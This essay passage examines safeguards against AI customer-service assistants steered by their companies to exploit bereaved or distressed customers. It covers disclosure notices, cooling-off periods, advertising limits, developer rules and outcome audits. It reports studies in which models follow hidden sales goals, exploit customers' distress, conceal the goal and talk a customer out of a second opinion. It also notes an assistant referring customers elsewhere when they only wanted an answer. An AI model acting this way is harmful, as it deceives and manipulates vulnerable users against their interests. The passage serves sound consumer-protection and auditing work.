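That may not be the whole explanation, because labels can fail even when they are informative. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy message. Some saw it labeled as written by an AI, others saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed people's views.

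A notice can matter more in a sale. The AI callers who offered loan renewals did far worse once they disclosed that they were not human. The notice is therefore most useful where customers would otherwise assume a person is talking or writing to them, as readers of an insurer's claims emails might. It may also protect their privacy. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people shared more about themselves and felt more supported if they believed the chatbot was a person.

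Repeating the notice throughout a conversation could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper in which two researchers argue that constant reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. This is a hypothesis, and according to Michigan State University (2026), where one of them works, the researchers want studies of how best to word reminders.

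Utah limits the duty to disclose AI use to situations where disclosure is more likely to matter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, a company there must tell customers they are dealing with AI only if they ask or the interaction is "high-risk". An interaction can be high-risk if the system collects sensitive personal information and plays a part in a significant financial decision. The widow's question about $200,000 may well qualify as high-risk.

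### Disclosing what the company wants

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

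A vaguer disclosure had less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people when an ordinary search page moved those books towards the top, and by 61.2% when an AI assistant had instructions to promote them. When people were warned in advance and the books were labelled "Sponsored", the assistant's figure was 55.5%. The margin of error on that drop is about seven points, so the disclosure may have had a modest effect or none.

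Several differences could explain why one disclosure worked better. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product but doesn't reveal that the assistant was instructed to persuade. The shoppers also had less reason to resist, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Someone choosing between 1% and 4% interest has more at stake. In the policy experiment, participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas real customers could leave as soon as they read the card.

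A useful notice to the widow would have to be specific: "We have told this assistant to encourage you to keep your money with us. We profit if you do." Few insurers would want to publish that, so a rule requiring it might work mainly by leading them to drop the instruction. But a company could also write a misleading notice, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

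### When an adviser admits to a bonus

Disclosure can backfire when it comes from the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) tested this on 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man posing as a professional interviewer offered each passenger $5 to complete a short survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10. The lottery was worth $4.72 on average, and the interviewer earned 50 cents whenever someone chose it.

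| What the interviewer did | Passengers who chose the lottery |
|---|---|
| Gave no advice | 8% |
| Recommended the lottery | 20% |
| Mentioned that it carried some risk, then recommended it | 17% |
| Disclosed his bonus, then recommended it | 42% |

The differences between the first three groups could be due to chance, but the jump to 42% is unlikely to be. The version that mentioned a risk shows that a longer conversation wasn't enough to produce the jump.

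The researchers attribute the result to two opposing effects. Learning about the bonus made passengers trust the interviewer less, which should have led more of them to take the cash. But it also made refusal awkward, because turning down advice from someone who has admitted a conflict of interest can look like an accusation of dishonesty. The researchers call this worry insinuation anxiety. Some people may also feel that the adviser has in effect asked for a favour.

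The result calls for some caution. Disclosure raised the share of women who chose the lottery from 15% to 47%, but the share of men went from 32% to 29%. Each of those groups had only 21 to 25 men, too few to tell whether men are immune. In three further experiments, people imagined a doctor who disclosed a conflict of interest, and their willingness to follow the advice stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspect that people underestimate how uncomfortable it would be to actually refuse.

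*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports six experiments that show how to weaken the effect. Strangers advised each other on which of two dice to roll for prizes. One die had clearly better prizes, but the adviser gained only if the other person chose the worse one. In one experiment, when advisers disclosed this conflict of interest themselves and recommended the worse die, 92% of people followed the advice. The rate fell to 72% when the organisers disclosed the conflict instead, and to 47% when people also knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure.

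Time away from the adviser helped too. In another experiment, 88% chose the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict. After the adviser left, everyone could decide again, and 43% of those who had followed the advice switched, leaving 50% of all participants with the worse die. Some pressure remained even in private. Among people who made their only decision alone, 59% followed bad advice after a disclosure, compared with 15% of those who received no disclosure.

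All these advisers were human. An assistant has no feelings to hurt, and borrowers in China seemed less bound by promises to a machine, so the awkwardness may be weaker in a chat. But many people stayed polite to a companion chatbot that tried to stop them leaving, and a warm assistant that says it earns nothing unless the widow stays might put her under similar pressure. Until someone tests this, it would be safer to put the disclosure in a notice outside the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's successful disclosure was outside the conversation too, and their chatbot never mentioned its own instructions.

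Disclosure laws can also work by changing what advisers do. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews mixed evidence from American medicine. In one study, telling patients about their doctors' financial ties made them more aware of the ties but did not affect their trust or whether they kept appointments. But a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite other studies in which disclosure improved the quality of advice. In one of the imagined-doctor experiments, people trusted a doctor more if the doctor could say there was nothing to gain, which suggests that disclosure may give advisers a reason to give up their conflicts of interest.

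### Rights to cancel and time to think

American law gives customers three days to cancel certain contracts, such as most door-to-door sales. Legislators hoped that people would reconsider once the salesperson had gone. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses required to offer this right and found that few customers use it. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that no customer had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right in person.

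The sellers reported these figures themselves, and sellers who mention the right to cancel aloud may differ from the others in other ways. Low cancellation rates might also mean that customers are happy, though another study makes that less likely to be the full explanation. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison describes an online survey of 759 Australians. When offered a cooling-off period, they did not change their minds even if they thought the alternative was better. People tend to value something more once they own it, and admitting a mistake takes effort.

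Harrison proposes reversing the default, so that a contract signed at home would lapse unless the customer contacted the seller 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller could not contact the customer in the meantime. This fits the dice experiments, where many people switched when the organisers actively offered the choice again. Asking people to decide again seems to help more than giving them a right to cancel that they have to remember.

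The widow can withdraw her money at any time, which is better than a cooling-off period. Yet about a quarter of real retained asset accounts are still open after four years. Some beneficiaries no doubt want them, but being free to withdraw clearly doesn't lead everyone to do it. Under Harrison's rule, the insurer would pay her the $200,000 unless she confirmed a few days later that she wanted its account. An assistant that offered to set up the account "now" would then gain much less by rushing her.

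A compulsory wait would be harmful where a decision really is urgent. A family with a 5pm deadline for collecting a body can't wait two days to confirm a contract. The law could let the family book the collection at once and confirm the rest of the funeral later. In the British survey, the firm that collected the body usually arranged the whole funeral, and separating the two decisions might make that less common. No one seems to have tested this with bereaved families.

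### Keeping sales out of supportive conversations

Someone confiding their grief to an assistant is poorly placed to notice a sales pitch, so one solution is to forbid the pitch. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) regulate chatbots that offer mental health support. According to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025), these chatbots must clearly label any advertising, and companies may not use what users disclose to customise it. The state can fine a company $2,500 for each offence. ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* adds that a company can use a detailed compliance policy as a defence.

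Nevada went further in the same year. According to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, Nevada forbids AI systems to provide mental healthcare or claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000. That removes the supportive conversation along with the advertising, which is a serious loss for people who have no one else to talk to at night.

Some indirect evidence supports a separation. In one version of Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the assistant placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than with the search page. The rate rose to 61.2% only when the assistant argued for the books. Removing the argument from the conversation may do far more good than labelling it. However, the shoppers were not in distress, and nobody has measured how either state's law has affected users.

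Utah's rule allows labelled advertisements, although the "Sponsored" label in that experiment made little difference. The rule's ban on customised advertising looks more valuable. But the Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* apply to a mental health chatbot that advertises "a specific product or service". An insurer's claims assistant is probably not a mental health chatbot, even if it sounds kind. A bereavement app is more likely to count as one.

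A complete ban could also keep useful information from customers. The honest replies to the widow describe the insurer's own account, and she needs to know its interest rate. A better rule might let the assistant answer questions about products and compare them, but forbid it to recommend the company's own or bring up a sale the customer hasn't asked about.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses AI agents in terms of the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. In its example, an AI agent buys from a more expensive seller because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user still pays less than the maximum they had set, but the agent has been disloyal. The paper suggests that companies may have to build walls between their services. For an insurer, that could mean keeping bereavement conversations from the sales department, so that a widow's remark about feeling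 lost is not used as a sales lead.

### Limits on what a company can instruct

A model's developer can forbid the companies that deploy it from using it against their customers, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Companies may restrict and adjust Claude's behaviour, but whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. It should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which covers everything from strict safety limits to traits such as empathy.

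Such rules protect customers only if the models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check this, in which one model writes test questions for each published rule, a second answers them, and a third judges whether the answers comply. The project tested 16 models on 2,360 such questions, based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This method makes audits cheap, but their quality depends on the judging model.

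In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test using secret sales goals. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions with two options each, asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the cases where it had a clear preference. Then they added a line to the system prompt telling the model to get the customer to take the other option. In one case, an airline customer short of money could have a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but with the goal it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

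Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. The nine models with public weights did so in 54% of replies, up from 14% without the goal. This rose to 63% when they were also told that management and the legal team had approved the goal. Three Gemini models pushed the company's option in 87% to 91% of replies.

OpenAI's newer models pushed the goal much less often. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 67% of replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31%, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2% or fewer under any of the instructions. A developer can evidently build a model that refuses to sell customers something it would advise against, although Jiang and colleagues don't establish what caused the drop. They tested no Claude models, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's rule works.

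A limit built into one model doesn't protect customers of a company that uses another. An insurer that disliked a model's refusals could switch to one that refuses less often, or fine-tune one whose weights are public. This is a good reason for regulators to place the duty to protect customers on the insurer as well as the developer.

### Testing and training models

Jiang and colleagues' method also works as a test that a company could run before releasing an assistant. Each simulated customer wrote one of two nearly identical messages. An anxious customer said they could not think straight, and a calm one said they could take their time. The researchers counted how often the model used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the company's option, and calculated

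targeting = (distressed, with goal − distressed, without goal) − (calm, with goal − calm, without goal).

As an invented example, suppose the sales goal raises this rate from 4% to 30% for distressed customers and from 3% to 15% for calm ones. Targeting is the difference between the two increases, 26 − 12 = 14 percentage points. Subtracting the calm customers' increase removes the effect of pushiness unrelated to distress.

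In the actual test, distress added 6.7 points for the models with public weights and 19.4 points for the newest Gemini model. Financial strain added 10.4 and 21.6 points, respectively. About 70% of the sentences that used a customer's distress promised emotional relief. For example, an insurer's assistant might write, "Keep it with us and that's one less thing to worry about." This sounds caring, so a reviewer looking only for rudeness or threats would miss it.

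Testing only calm customers would also miss errors like those that warm models made with sad users in the Nature study. But a test with a few scripted sentences can miss problems too. When Jiang and colleagues told models to hide the goal and sound neutral, the models with public weights stopped targeting distress but kept targeting money worries. Each conversation was also just one message and one reply, whereas a real customer might return to the same worry for an hour.

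A company that finds a problem can change the assistant's instructions or arrange further training. Tests of sycophancy in recent models make it reasonable to expect an assistant to be both kind and accurate. But those tests examine only what models write, and no trial has yet shown that such changes help bereaved customers make better decisions.

### Human handover and independent advice

Passing a distressed customer to a person is perhaps the most popular safeguard, and one of the least tested for this purpose. A person can notice confusion, make an exception and take responsibility for a promise. But if that person earns commission, the handover only replaces one conflict of interest with another. For the handover to protect the customer, the employee should have no sales target and should be able to see and correct what the assistant has said.

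Handover to a human may also come too late. In the Chinese debt collection trial, the human callers who took over the AI's cases never fully made up the shortfall. That hurt the lender, not the borrowers, but it suggests that a human doesn't automatically undo the effects of an earlier conversation with an AI.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and refer a customer elsewhere when they only wanted an answer, as a model in Shi and colleagues' tests sometimes did. If the widow asks where her money can go, the assistant should tell her both interest rates, even if it also gives her a helpline number.

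Independent advice deals better with the conflict of interest because the adviser doesn't gain from the sale. It is most useful for large decisions. A $300 fee makes sense if it prevents a $6,000 loss, but leaves little benefit if it only prevents a $500 loss from a month's delay. For a simple question, a link to a free and neutral source, such as the consumer alert from American insurance regulators, may be enough.

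Sah and colleagues cite research in which advisers gave more biased advice when they knew that their clients might seek a second opinion, apparently because they felt freer to pursue their own profit. An assistant might also discourage the customer from asking anyone else. In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a model that had been told its goal was company policy talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery. When customers mentioned that they had no one to talk to, the most common way models exploited this was to offer to be the one the customer could rely on. A rule against discouraging outside advice would be easy to write and fairly easy to check.

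### Comparing what customers end up with

Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect steering, because customers often like an assistant that steers them. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, shoppers rated their experience higher with the AI than with the search page. A company could instead read the conversations or compare the results.

Software can help detect exploitative replies. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to separate replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best program was right 83% of the time when it saw both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose models asked the same question without this training were right at most 62% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The trained programs made more mistakes on replies to vulnerable customers, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences share many of the same words.

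When exploitation is rare, a program with 83% accuracy flags mostly innocent replies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sales replies exploit the customer, and the program correctly classifies 83% of each kind. It would flag about 17 exploitative replies and about 167 innocent ones. Only about 9% of the flagged replies would be exploitative, so a person would still have to read them.

Proving that a company asked for the exploitation is harder. When the system prompt included an instruction to hide the goal, programs trained only on openly pursued goals did little better than chance at detecting whether a goal existed. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the programs on several styles of concealment helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals so auditors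 could look them up.

Comparing outcomes doesn't require anyone to interpret the wording. In a hypothetical example, an insurer owes $200,000 each to recently bereaved beneficiaries and to customers whose savings policies have matured, and it offers them all its 1% account. It randomly gives half of each group a plain, complete explanation and the other half its usual warm assistant. A year later, it counts how many people left all the money in the account.

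| | Plain explanation | Warm assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved customers | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Other customers | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

If the insurer looked only at the warm assistant, it would see a 21-point gap between bereaved customers and the rest. Some of that gap is not due to the assistant, because bereaved customers were slower to move their money even after a plain explanation. The assistant's additional effect on them is 15 − 4 = 11 points.

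If 1,000 bereaved customers used the warm assistant, 150 more would leave their money in the account than if they were given the plain explanation. Each would give up $6,000 in interest, for a total of $900,000, of which $660,000 reflects the additional effect on bereaved people. The insurer couldn't tell from these figures whether those customers valued the convenience or misunderstood their options, but a gap of that size would justify reading their conversations. An insurer should run such an experiment only with replies it believes to be honest, because it would be wrong to mislead bereaved people to measure the harm.

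The same comparison could cover the size of claims settlements or the price of a funeral. The British funeral inquiry's analysis of firms' profits is a partial precedent. No company in the cases above has published such a comparison for its assistant, and a regulator would probably have to demand one. A life insurer knows which customers are bereaved, but other companies would have to infer distress from what people write, and might then misuse the inference.

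The method also needs many customers. With 1,000 in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 11-point result is about 5.5 points, and with 100 in each it would be more than 17. An assistant that had learned to mislead only the most susceptible 2% of beneficiaries would shift the average by at most two points, and shrinking the margin of error to two points would take nearly 8,000 customers in each group. An auditor who suspected this kind of targeting would do better to start by reading what the assistant told the customers who had lost the most.
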